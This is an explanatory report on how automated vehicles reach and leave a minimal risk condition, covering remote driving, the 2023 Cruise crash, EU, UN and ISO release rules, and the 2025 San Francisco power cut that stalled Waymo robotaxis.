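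The formula suggests two more practical ways to keep the risk of each stop within the limit. One is to keep the vehicle out of places where even the safest stop still possible after a plausible fault would be too dangerous. The other is to give the vehicle more options after a fault, so that it can reach a safer place to stop.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, connect the two approaches. A safety case that is valid only inside the operational design domain requires a strategy to keep the vehicle from operating outside it, and the minimal risk condition is part of this strategy. They also argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because one type of stop cannot suit every degree of degradation. A car with minor damage could drive to a depot, one with a serious fault could pull onto the shoulder, and one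 that can barely steer would stop in its lane.

Suppose an automated car develops a fault as it enters a 1-kilometre tunnel without a shoulder. If it may drive at 40 km/h with the fault, it needs 90 seconds to get out. The manufacturer can fit backup steering, brakes, sensors and computers that will reliably work for that long, or keep its cars out of the tunnel. The backup systems make every car more expensive. Keeping the cars out means a detour for passengers and may put the cars on streets with more pedestrians.

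A design can also combine the approaches after a fault has occurred. Brettin and colleagues describe Colwell and colleagues' restricted operational domain, in which a damaged vehicle continues only in the conditions its remaining equipment can handle. If a sensor failure halves the detection range, the car may still be able to drive on slow streets. Braking at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a car with a detection range of 40 metres can stop within that distance from 58 km/h. With a range of 20 metres, its limit is about 39 km/h. Driving slowly may let the car reach a parking space, but on a fast road the difference in speed from other traffic creates another danger.

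### Remote driving and a lost connection

Brettin and colleagues take the first approach in a 2026 paper, which they have submitted to a journal. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can still stop itself properly.

Companies often choose where to allow remote driving based on the quality of the mobile network. The paper argues that this is a weak basis for a safety case. A manufacturer can add a second computer to a car, but it doesn't control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them. Redundant network links help, but they can't guarantee a connection. Under the proposed change, companies would have to show that the vehicle can stop safely when the connection fails, rather than that the connection is reliable.

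The ADS already in the car is the obvious backup for a remote driver, but it may fail to stop the car properly outside its operational design domain, as in the construction site example earlier. Inside the domain, it is unclear why the car needs a remote driver at all. Companies often promote remote operation as a way to extend an ADS's domain, but the backup is weakest in that case.

The paper's solution is a dedicated system whose only task is to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Its limits determine where remote driving is allowed. Such a system contradicts the ISO standard, which treats the manoeuvre as a function within the ADS. It is plausible because stopping at a construction site requires less than driving through it. For example, the system would not have to understand a worker's hand signals, but it would still have to detect the worker.

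Earlier researchers cited by Brettin and colleagues proposed an even simpler method. The remote driver keeps a corridor in front of the vehicle free, so that the vehicle can brake safely inside it if the connection fails. A vehicle that takes 0.5 seconds to detect the loss and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a corridor of about 13 metres at 30 km/h and 31 metres at 50 km/h. The method protects people ahead of the vehicle, but not those in another vehicle close behind. Pedestrians can also step into the corridor after the connection has failed, so the vehicle still needs its own collision avoidance.

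Existing rules only partly address this problem. According to the paper, the British guideline BSI Flex 1886 calls for enough self-driving capability on board to stop safely when the link degrades or fails. It describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and the problem as a matter for further research. A recent German regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a minimal risk manoeuvre and takes network coverage into account, but does not specify in detail how the manoeuvre must work.

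The proposal is a sound principle for choosing routes, because it accounts for what will happen if the connection fails. Its practical value depends on the dedicated system, which the paper illustrates with a use case but does not test on the road. If the system needed nearly all the capabilities of an ADS, a remote driver could not take the car much further than the ADS could. A simpler system would allow more routes, but might stop the car in worse places. One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that offers remotely driven cars, so the paper reflects both practical experience and a commercial interest in a workable rule.

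### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Moving to a better place is not always safer than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

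The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and published its analysis in January 2024. The taxi was travelling at about 30 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. Its software was no longer tracking her position accurately and classified the event as a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to leave the traffic lane after this type of collision, so the car moved off and reached about 12 km/h.

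A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software did not correctly classify or track them. The vehicle stopped the second time because a rear wheel was on her leg and the software registered the unusual wheel movement as a fault, not because the software had detected her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

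Pulling over would have been reasonable if the classification had been correct, because leaving the lane after a light side collision with another car reduces the danger of a second crash. The flaw was that the software based its choice of manoeuvre on a single interpretation of the collision, when its information was particularly unreliable. Many sensors have difficulty detecting a person on the ground next to a car, and the impact can damage sensors or move them out of position.

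A rough calculation shows how certain the software would need to be that nobody is trapped under the car before it pulls over. Suppose that moving the car always seriously injures a person trapped underneath and is otherwise harmless, and that leaving it in the lane until help arrives has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious injury on a slow city street. Pulling over is then safer only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. On a dark motorway, where staying in the lane might have a 1-in-100 chance of causing such an injury, the threshold is 1 in 100.

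After a computer failure without a collision, it is extremely unlikely that someone is trapped, so the car should usually pull over if it can. After an impact whose cause the software cannot determine, it is much more likely that someone is trapped, and on a city street the car should stay where it is. The crash is therefore a strong reason not to move after such an impact, but only a weak reason to avoid shoulder stops in general.

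Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the recall notice, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, the car could try to pull over when it should have remained stationary. The update was meant to keep the car stationary in such cases. It did not remove the car's ability to pull over in other situations.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 39 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent at one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher estimate better.

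California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, both because it considered the vehicles unsafe for the public and because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown it footage of the first stop but not of the pull-over. Cruise disputed this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. It also found that the employees had not described the dragging aloud.

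European rules do not entirely prevent a manufacturer from making the same design choice. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission's text does not make clear whether a car that has already stopped in a lane should look for a safer place. A manufacturer could have the car pull over, citing the requirement to stop in the safest possible place. A more cautious one could keep the car still until somebody has checked underneath it, citing the requirement to give the highest priority to protecting human life.

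The newer rules for automated valet parking are clearer. A car must go directly to the minimal risk condition when the system recognises that the car has been damaged. At parking speeds, there is little reason to keep moving. The rule still leaves a gap, because a soft impact with a person may cause no damage for the system to recognise.

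## Who may release a stopped automated vehicle

A car in a minimal risk condition eventually has to move again, either to finish its trip or to reach a workshop. Under the railway rule book, the signaller decides whether a stopped train may move. The rules for automated vehicles vary much more. Depending on the text, the vehicle's own software, a remote operator or a driver at the scene can release the vehicle.

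### Self-checks, an operator or both

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has two clauses on release, both in Annex II. Point 5.3 allows a vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. After a traffic accident, point 2.1.5 allows the ADS to resume normal operation only after confirmation that the vehicle is in a "safe operational state". In both cases, the confirmation comes from self-checks of the ADS "or/and" from an on-board or remote operator.

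This wording permits three designs. The vehicle can check itself and drive on, an operator's confirmation can be enough, or the release can require both. The manufacturer chooses, because the regulation mentions operators only "if applicable", meaning if the vehicle's safety concept includes one. If it doesn't, self-checks are the only way to release the vehicle.

An operator cannot easily overrule a fault that the software has detected. If an operator released a car with a failed steering motor, the ADS would still be required to stop for that failure, so it should stop the car again or keep it from moving. The operator's confirmation is more useful for problems the software cannot diagnose, such as a passenger's illness.

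The two clauses require different evidence. If a flooded road caused the stop, a person or system must establish that the water has gone. A collision is already over, so the regulation instead requires a check of the vehicle's state. But a vehicle can be in working order with an injured person underneath it. On a narrow reading of point 2.1.5, the Cruise taxi could have passed this check before it dragged the pedestrian.

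The regulation also lets an operator ask the ADS to move a stranded vehicle to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h and with whatever performance it has left. This is difficult to reconcile with point 5.3. If a broken lidar caused the stop, the vehicle leaves the minimal risk condition when it moves, even though the lidar is still broken. Such a move is best read as an exception, since it would be of little use if only vehicles without faults could make it. The regulation does not specify what the operator must check beforehand.

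The vehicle has to record each request to a remote operator and each input from one, but the list of required events has no separate entry for leaving the minimal risk condition. If a vehicle released itself and then crashed, investigators might have to infer from other entries when and why the ADS released it.

### Cars with a driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, is much stricter. It requires the system to switch itself off at the end of every minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may not move away without manual input, and its hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off.

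The driver can then drive away manually. To use the automated system again, the driver needs a new "engine start/run cycle", roughly switching the car off and on, and must then deliberately activate the system. Activation works only under these conditions, among others:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and is available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no failure that affects safe operation.
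- The data recorder works.
- The road and the weather are suitable.

These steps resemble the reset and restart of a robot. The new run cycle only makes activation possible, and the driver still has to press a button. The self-check may show that a fault has gone, but switching the car off and on does not.

The regulation treats emergency braking differently. If the system brakes to a standstill to avoid an imminent collision, the car may drive off again automatically. In that case the system has worked as intended, whereas a minimal risk manoeuvre means that the system has failed or the driver has not responded.

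An unresponsive driver may be asleep or ill. Before the system activates, it must detect at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. These clauses do not require this check before the driver drives away manually. A driver who wakes up confused on the hard shoulder could therefore pull out into traffic, even though the system would not take over from them.

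The term "engine start/run cycle" suits combustion engines better than electric cars. British experts proposed technology-neutral wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2024). A later amendment, Supplement 4, revises the terminology for the system's status after such a cycle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that all 37 parties present voted for it in June 2025. It took effect on 11 January 2026, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). A manufacturer should check the amended text before deciding what counts as a new cycle in an electric car.

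### Automated parking

Under the European Commission's valet-parking rules, a car may leave the minimal risk condition when a driver takes over manually. The word "may" does not make clear whether this is the only way. The general rules, including the one on self-checks, also apply to parking.

Two other provisions suggest that somebody usually has to come to the car. The parking function remains active only until the car reaches the minimal risk condition. In normal operation, a user can activate the function only in a parking space or at a designated handover place, and a car stopped halfway up a ramp is in neither. A stationary car is less dangerous where traffic moves at parking speeds than on a motorway, but it can block everybody behind it until a driver arrives.

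Many stops do not need a release, including stops for obstacles and for the positioning errors mentioned earlier. In one of the approval tests, the car must stop for an object in its path and continue when the path is clear.

How a manufacturer classifies a stop therefore determines whether the release rules apply. Suppose a car cannot detect the lane markings in heavy spray and waits at the roadside for ten seconds. It can continue by itself if its designers classify the stop as a pause in normal driving, but if they classify it as a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person or system must first confirm that the cause has gone. A strict release rule gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the first classification, so the approval authority should examine how they classify stops.

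### The ISO standard and the 2026 UN rules

The only published study devoted to leaving the minimal risk condition appears to be a preprint by Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*. They report that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction with the system before operation resumes. This is stricter than the EU regulation, which a car could satisfy by releasing itself after passing its self-checks.

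"Human interaction" is a weak condition for release if pressing a button can satisfy it. Someone who presses the button without looking delays the release but provides no evidence that it is safe. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standards do not specify whether the person is in the vehicle or at a distance.

GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed guidance on the 2026 UN rules covers the stop but includes no condition for moving off again. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to justify their release procedures in their safety cases.

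The following table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who or what confirms the release | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| EU driverless vehicles, in general | Self-checks, an operator or both | The cause of the stop has gone |
| EU driverless vehicles, after an accident | Self-checks, an operator or both | The vehicle is in a safe operational state |
| EU automated parking | A driver, although the general rule also applies | The car is in manual mode and a driver drives it |
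| UN Regulation No. 157, driving away | The driver, by manual input | No condition stated |
| UN Regulation No. 157, using the system again | The driver, after a new run cycle | Among other things, no relevant failure and a passed self-check |
| ISO 23793-1, as Kröger and Brettin report it | A person | Human interaction has taken place |

### Who approves a manoeuvre and who drives

Under the EU regulation, a remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route or help passengers. The operator may not drive, and the ADS continues to steer and brake even after the operator approves its proposal.

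To support these decisions, the vehicle needs cameras that show its interior and surroundings, and passengers need a way to call the operator. The operator must also be able to open a power-operated door. The regulation does not require a camera view under the vehicle.

If the ADS can no longer move the vehicle, somebody has to drive it manually. If the vehicle was designed without an ordinary driving mode, manual driving is limited to 6 km/h. The person can walk beside the vehicle with a remote control, staying within 10 metres and in direct sight of it. Unless it has failed, the ADS must keep detecting obstacles and help the person to stop. A manufacturer that wants people to drive the vehicle faster has to give it a driver's seat and have it approved as a dual-mode vehicle, which can change between manual and automated driving only at standstill.

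At 6 km/h, a vehicle travels 100 metres in a minute, enough to clear a junction or enter a side street. Reaching a workshop 5 kilometres away would take 50 minutes, so a truck would normally have to carry the vehicle there.

The EU regulation governs the approval of vehicle types and leaves member states free to regulate how the vehicles operate on their roads. A member state could therefore require a person to release a stopped vehicle, even if EU type approval would allow the vehicle to release itself.

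German and Swiss rules describe the person's task in more detail, as Kröger and Brettin explain. Germany calls the role technical supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*), and Switzerland calls it "operator". In both countries, this person checks the manoeuvre the ADS proposes for returning to traffic, then accepts it or chooses from several proposals.

In Germany, the stationary vehicle can also prompt the person to suggest a different manoeuvre. The ADS must accept the suggestion before anybody carries it out, so either the person or the software can block a manoeuvre. The person may have to deactivate the ADS to carry it out. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot leave the minimal risk condition by itself, only a remote driver who is at the scene may move the vehicle. This is similar to the EU rule on remote controls with a range of 10 metres.

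The rules describe the operator's qualifications in some detail, including advanced technical training, a course with the manufacturer and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. An operator should also be reliable, stay attentive during monotonous work and be able to talk to passengers. Kröger and Brettin find the description of the work much vaguer. An employer can therefore check an applicant's qualifications more easily than a new operator can find out what evidence is sufficient to release a car.

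The British guideline BSI Flex 1887 contains requirements for remote operators and the organisations that employ them. The United States relies at federal level on manufacturers' voluntary safety self-assessments, and Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification there for leaving the minimal risk condition.

### Reasons for stopping

What somebody must check before a release depends on why the vehicle stopped. Kröger and Brettin therefore compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre from published sources and their own experience. They limited the study to privately used cars and do not claim that the list is complete. It has three groups:

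- Seventeen reasons concern driving problems inside the operational design domain. They include a crash, a software error, a lost radio connection and sudden ice.
- Four concern reaching or passing the limits of the domain, for example because the sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- Six concern events that the designers did not expect or consider, such as a hazard more severe than they assumed or incorrect behaviour by passengers.

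The groups overlap. For example, the list includes local fog as a driving problem inside the domain, whereas the EU regulation names fog as a condition that can define the domain's limits. The group matters less for the release than whether the cause can disappear by itself and whether the vehicle can detect that it has. The next table applies this test to some of the reasons, but its assessments are not part of the study.

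| Reason for the stop | Can the cause disappear by itself? | Can a self-check confirm that it has? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or heavy rain | Yes | Usually, if the sensors measure visibility |
| Lost radio connection | Yes | Yes, but it may fail again |
| Object on the road | Sometimes | Yes, if the sensors can see the whole path |
| Software error | After a computer restart, perhaps | Only if the check does not depend on the same software |
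| Failed sensor or power supply | No, unless the fault is intermittent | It can find many faults, but a failed part needs repair |
| Crash | No | Not reliably, because somebody may be next to or under the car |
| Event nobody considered | Unknown | No, because nobody designed a check for it |

Kröger and Brettin then worked out what could happen after five of the stops. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they drew scenario trees, which start from a cause and branch at yes-or-no questions until they reach an outcome.

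One of the trees covers a failure of the internal power supply. A simplified version could have five yes-or-no questions: has a backup taken over, is the car in a traffic lane, is there enough charge to reach the shoulder, do the cameras and the radio still have power, and can a passenger respond? The answers give 32 combinations, although some cannot occur. An operator may have to work through the questions in a minute or two, using data from a car that is losing power.

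In most cases, the participants expected the vehicle to start the manoeuvre and reach a stable stop. In some, it would have kept driving under conditions that violated traffic rules or its own design. Many branches ended with the vehicle temporarily returning to traffic to reduce the danger, which sometimes left the operator responsible for a moving vehicle with a partly defective ADS.

The trees do not include probabilities, so they cannot show how often any of these outcomes would occur. The study also did not observe operators at work. Its results show what can happen and how many questions a release can involve, which is enough to support the criticism that the rules are too general.

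Kröger and Brettin's main finding is that European, German, Swiss and US federal rules, like the ISO standards, cover how a vehicle comes to a standstill much better than what happens afterwards. The rules barely address partial failures. If a car has lost its backup power supply but otherwise works normally, they do not specify whether it may finish the trip, may drive slowly to a workshop or must wait for a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin also found no guidance in the rules on removing vehicles from the road when they cannot return to traffic at all.

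The claim in the paper's conclusion that regulations demand an external qualified person is slightly too strong. The EU regulation requires an operator only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one.

### A stop on the motorway

Kröger and Brettin give the example of a car that has stopped in a motorway traffic lane. The operator can leave it there, have it limp to the shoulder, or let it rejoin traffic. Stopping in the lane may have been the best choice available to the ADS, but Kröger and Brettin consider the position so dangerous that the operator has a strong incentive to move the car.

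Moving the car has its own dangers. The connection could fail halfway and leave the car in a worse place, for example across two lanes. A damaged car could swerve towards faster traffic. Drivers who have seen a stationary car with its hazard lights on may not expect it to move.

Low speed is another problem. A car that needs 15 metres to reach the shoulder from the adjacent lane takes 9 seconds at the EU limit of 6 km/h. A vehicle approaching at 130 km/h covers 325 metres in that time. From the far lane of a three-lane motorway, reaching the shoulder takes about 27 seconds, during which approaching traffic covers nearly a kilometre. In that case, the operator might have to wait for the police to stop the traffic.

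Rejoining traffic requires a large gap too. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 14 seconds and 193 metres to reach 100 km/h. A vehicle approaching from behind at a constant 130 km/h covers about 500 metres in the same time, so it has to be more than 300 metres behind when the car sets off.

The study ranks the options only for illustration and gives no values, so the figures here are invented to show how an operator could compare them. The chance of a serious crash is 0.2 per cent for each minute in the lane, 0.01 per cent for each minute on the shoulder and 1 per cent for limping to the shoulder. For rejoining, it is 0.5 per cent if the ADS is sound and 20.5 per cent if it is still faulty. A recovery truck arrives after 30 minutes, and the operator takes two minutes to decide.

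| Option | Waiting in the lane | Moving | Waiting on the shoulder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 6.0% | None | None | 6.0% |
| Limp to the shoulder | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Rejoin, ADS sound | 0.4% | 0.5% | None | 0.9% |
| Rejoin, ADS still faulty | 0.4% | 20.5% | None | 20.9% |

The operator does not know whether the ADS is still faulty. If q is the probability that it is, the risk of rejoining is 0.9 + 20q per cent. The risk of limping is 1.7 per cent, so rejoining is safer only if q is below 4 per cent. The operator therefore has to be more than 96 per cent certain that the fault has gone.

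Slow decisions also increase risk. If the operator takes ten minutes to decide instead of two, the risk of limping to the shoulder rises from 1.7 to 3.2 per cent. Kröger and Brettin therefore give very high priority to checking immediately, after a stop at the limit of the operational design domain, whether the trip can continue.

The result changes if the car has already reached the shoulder. Waiting there for 30 minutes carries a 0.3 per cent risk, which is lower than the risk of rejoining even with a perfectly healthy ADS. So an operator may be right to leave the car there even after the rain that stopped it has ended. Point 5.3 permits a vehicle to leave once the cause of the stop has gone but does not require it to. The car still has to move eventually, and a recovery crew on the shoulder is also in danger, so the operator has to compare rejoining now with rejoining later or loading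 the car onto a truck.

Sometimes no option is acceptable, and the operator has to choose between a dangerous position and a dangerous manoeuvre, which could also have legal consequences. Kröger and Brettin would keep automated cars out of places where this could happen, as in the earlier tunnel example. A company planning a route would then have to work out how to get a stranded car out, as well as where the car would stop.

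### Letting the vehicle release itself

The main argument for letting a stopped vehicle release itself is that it can resume sooner. Kröger and Brettin summarise earlier work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues on the minimal risk condition, in which the acceptability of such stops depends on how often they occur, how dangerous the vehicle's position is, and how quickly somebody or something resolves them.

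Suppose a fleet makes 100 stops per million kilometres, and a stationary car has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury crash per minute. If a person releases each car after ten minutes, the stops cause 0.1 injury crashes per million kilometres. If half of the cars release themselves after one minute, the rate falls to 0.055. This reduction is lost if more than about 1 in 1,100 self-releases causes an injury crash that a person would have prevented. A manufacturer would need evidence from many thousands of releases to show that its system is below this limit.

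Self-release also works without a radio connection. Losing the connection is one of the reasons a car stops, and if a remote person always had to release it, the car would be stranded until the connection returned or somebody arrived. When a whole fleet stops at once, there may be too few operators to deal with every car quickly.

Kröger and Brettin add that human release is paradoxical, since developers justify automation partly by the errors of human drivers. An operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may suddenly have to understand a complex situation, perhaps while responsible for several other vehicles. The operator also relies mainly on the vehicle's own sensors, so a dirty camera that hides a cyclist from the software may hide the cyclist from the operator too.

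They think an improved ADS could check its own condition, plan how to leave the stopped position and carry out the plan. They consider this technically feasible but expect higher costs, greater complexity and some uncertainty that further development cannot remove. It is also unclear whether users would accept it. Their long-term goal is to do without outside assistance, but they regard remote and on-site help as indispensable while automated cars are being introduced.

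### Requiring a person

The argument for requiring a person to release a stopped vehicle is strongest when the software's assessment of its own condition may be wrong. A self-check can test only for faults that its designers thought of, and the same error can affect both the driving software and the check.

Suppose that in 10 per cent of stops the cause is still present when the check runs, and that the check never reports a fault in a healthy car. For a familiar cause, such as a broken wire, it detects 99 per cent of the remaining faults. The probability that a car which passes is still faulty is then

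0.1 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.1 per cent

For an unusual cause, the check might detect only half. The probability would then rise to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, which exceeds the 4 per cent limit for rejoining the motorway in the example above.

How much an operator lowers this probability depends on what the operator can see. With independent evidence, such as a roadside camera or a passenger's report, the operator might notice 80 per cent of the faults that the check missed, which would lower the probability to 1.1 per cent. If the operator sees only the vehicle's own data and notices 10 per cent of those faults, the probability falls only to 4.8 per cent, which is still above the limit. The signallers on the Cambrian line had a similar problem, because their screen depended on the server that had failed.

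A person can also judge situations the vehicle wasn't designed to handle, such as whether a police officer wants the car to stay or a frightened passenger is about to get out. Naming a person with the authority to refuse release makes it easier to establish later who made the decision. But a company could misuse this by blaming an operator who had only a few seconds to decide and a poor view of the scene.

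A rule that requires a person to release the car after every stop demands the same effort for a passing fog bank as for a collision. The EU's "or/and" lets a manufacturer treat them differently. A car that stopped for fog, and whose sensors worked throughout, could reasonably release itself once visibility is good enough again. After a collision or an unexplained stop, a person with independent evidence should decide whether to release the car, and a car with a failed part should go to a technician. A car that stops repeatedly for the same reason should also not be allowed to release itself, because each new stop suggests that the previous check was wrong.

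Such a scheme requires the vehicle to identify correctly why it stopped. The Cruise taxi wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. A vehicle should therefore release itself only when several independent signals indicate the same cause. An operator should take over when they conflict, for instance when the cameras detect no collision but the acceleration sensors have registered an impact.

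## When many vehicles wait for release at once

Passing a doubtful case to a remote operator works only if an operator is free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo robotaxis to request help faster than people could answer. Some cars blocked streets while they waited.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may proceed, and it waits for an answer before moving. The assistant does not drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

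Such an answer is in practice a human release, but a car waiting for one probably still counts as driving normally under the ISO standard, so the rules on leaving a minimal risk condition would not apply to it.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services:

- 12:00: the first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems.
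- About 15:00: Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power.
- About 17:00: requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer.
- About 17:55: Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or recall them.
- The next day: the service resumes, except in areas that still have no power.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of the cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, is a count of stops, and each car made nearly two on average.

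Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. Waymo points out that nobody can be certain a car needed help without examining each stop individually. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a stop. The stops were still enough to block streets.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA. That count includes cars parked out of the way of traffic, so it does not show how many blocked a road. The duration and location of each stop would be more informative, but at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. In early January the company had also withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled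 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it released the number three weeks later.

One clear advantage of the CPUC's definition is that a manufacturer cannot avoid it by classifying a stop as a pause in normal driving, because it depends on how long the car stands still and whether the car needs help.

### Ambulances, fire engines and a telephone hotline

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, emergency, fire and police departments, records 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 14:00 and midnight. There were six on the previous Saturday. The true number is probably higher, because staff put their ordinary duties before paperwork. Most reports came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service. In seven incidents a stopped car blocked public transport, and one transit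 vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The fire department's records contain three cases:

- The first crew to reach the substation fire, at 14:20, found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get through.
- A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 17:14. City staff called Waymo at 17:28, and at 17:55 they were still asking when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
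- A car on Grant Avenue blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher called Waymo at 17:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Meanwhile, the city's emergency number was receiving about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

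To move a car out of the way, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot reposition the car remotely, it may let a firefighter take control and move the car. The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency staff moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

At the hearing, the director of the emergency department said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo's representatives accepted that the city's emergency staff should not have this job. The problem also occurs outside blackouts. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Fast Company investigation, which found that calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have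 averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

A single power cut caused Waymo's backups to fail together. It increased the number of requests from cars and calls from dispatchers, and it disabled some of the company's buildings. Retrieval crews can also become a bottleneck. If ten crews had each needed half an hour per car, 63 retrievals would have taken more than three hours.

### How the queue grows

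Suppose that 20 operators answer requests and each answer takes one minute, so they clear 20 requests a minute. If cars send a requests a minute and the operators answer c a minute, the number waiting after t minutes is

(a − c) × t

and the last car in the queue waits for that number divided by c. With 30 requests a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last one waits 15 minutes. The next table shows how this result changes. All the figures are invented.

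| Change | Requests per minute | Cars answered per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait of the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Cars ask a fifth less often | 24 | 20 | 120 | 6 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 15 | 20 | None | None |
| Five more operators | 30 | 25 | 150 | 6 minutes |
| Ten more operators | 30 | 30 | None | None |
| One answer covers two cars | 30 | 40 | None | None |
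| Each answer takes 90 seconds | 30 | 13.3 | 500 | 37.5 minutes |

The queue grows only while requests arrive faster than operators can answer them, so a service that has run smoothly for years can fail within minutes. In the unchanged example, every car that sends a request after the fourth minute waits more than two minutes, which is 780 of the 900 cars that send requests in the half hour. Real requests also arrive in bursts, so the operators need some spare capacity even on a normal day.

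The last row shows a plausible complication. Congested streets are more confusing to assess, so an operator takes longer to give each answer when the most cars are waiting.

Extra operators help much less if they arrive late, so an early alert can help as much as a larger staff. If ten more operators join after half an hour, the queue stops growing, but 300 cars are still waiting. If 20 join instead, the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear.

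The formula overestimates the queue once a large part of the fleet is stuck, because a car that is already waiting sends no new request. A fleet of 829 moving cars would produce 30 requests a minute if each car asked for release about once every 28 minutes. At that rate per car, the queue would level off at about 276 cars. A third of the fleet would then be standing still, which would still affect other road users.

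An operator can give several cars one answer if the question is about something they share, such as whether the signal at a junction is out of order. Whether it is safe to cross now needs a separate answer for each car, because each faces different traffic. A mistake in a shared answer affects every car that receives it.

The order in which operators answer the vehicles also matters. Smith, a legal scholar, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Releasing a car does not help if another stationary car is in front of it. He suspects that many companies manage such queues poorly, and that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating about Waymo, which had not yet explained the stoppage when he first wrote. The company has since told the city that it uses a form of triage for operational problems.

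### How many people answer the requests

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all 3,000 cars sent a request at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. Answering the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would take about 12 minutes if all 70 assistants handled no other city.

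These figures come from a US Senate inquiry into seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether 70 assistants are enough. Suppose each request takes one minute. If each car sent one request an hour, 3,000 cars would send 50 a minute, keeping 50 of the 70 assistants busy on an ordinary day. If each car sent one every five hours, only ten would be busy, and the company could handle seven times as many requests.

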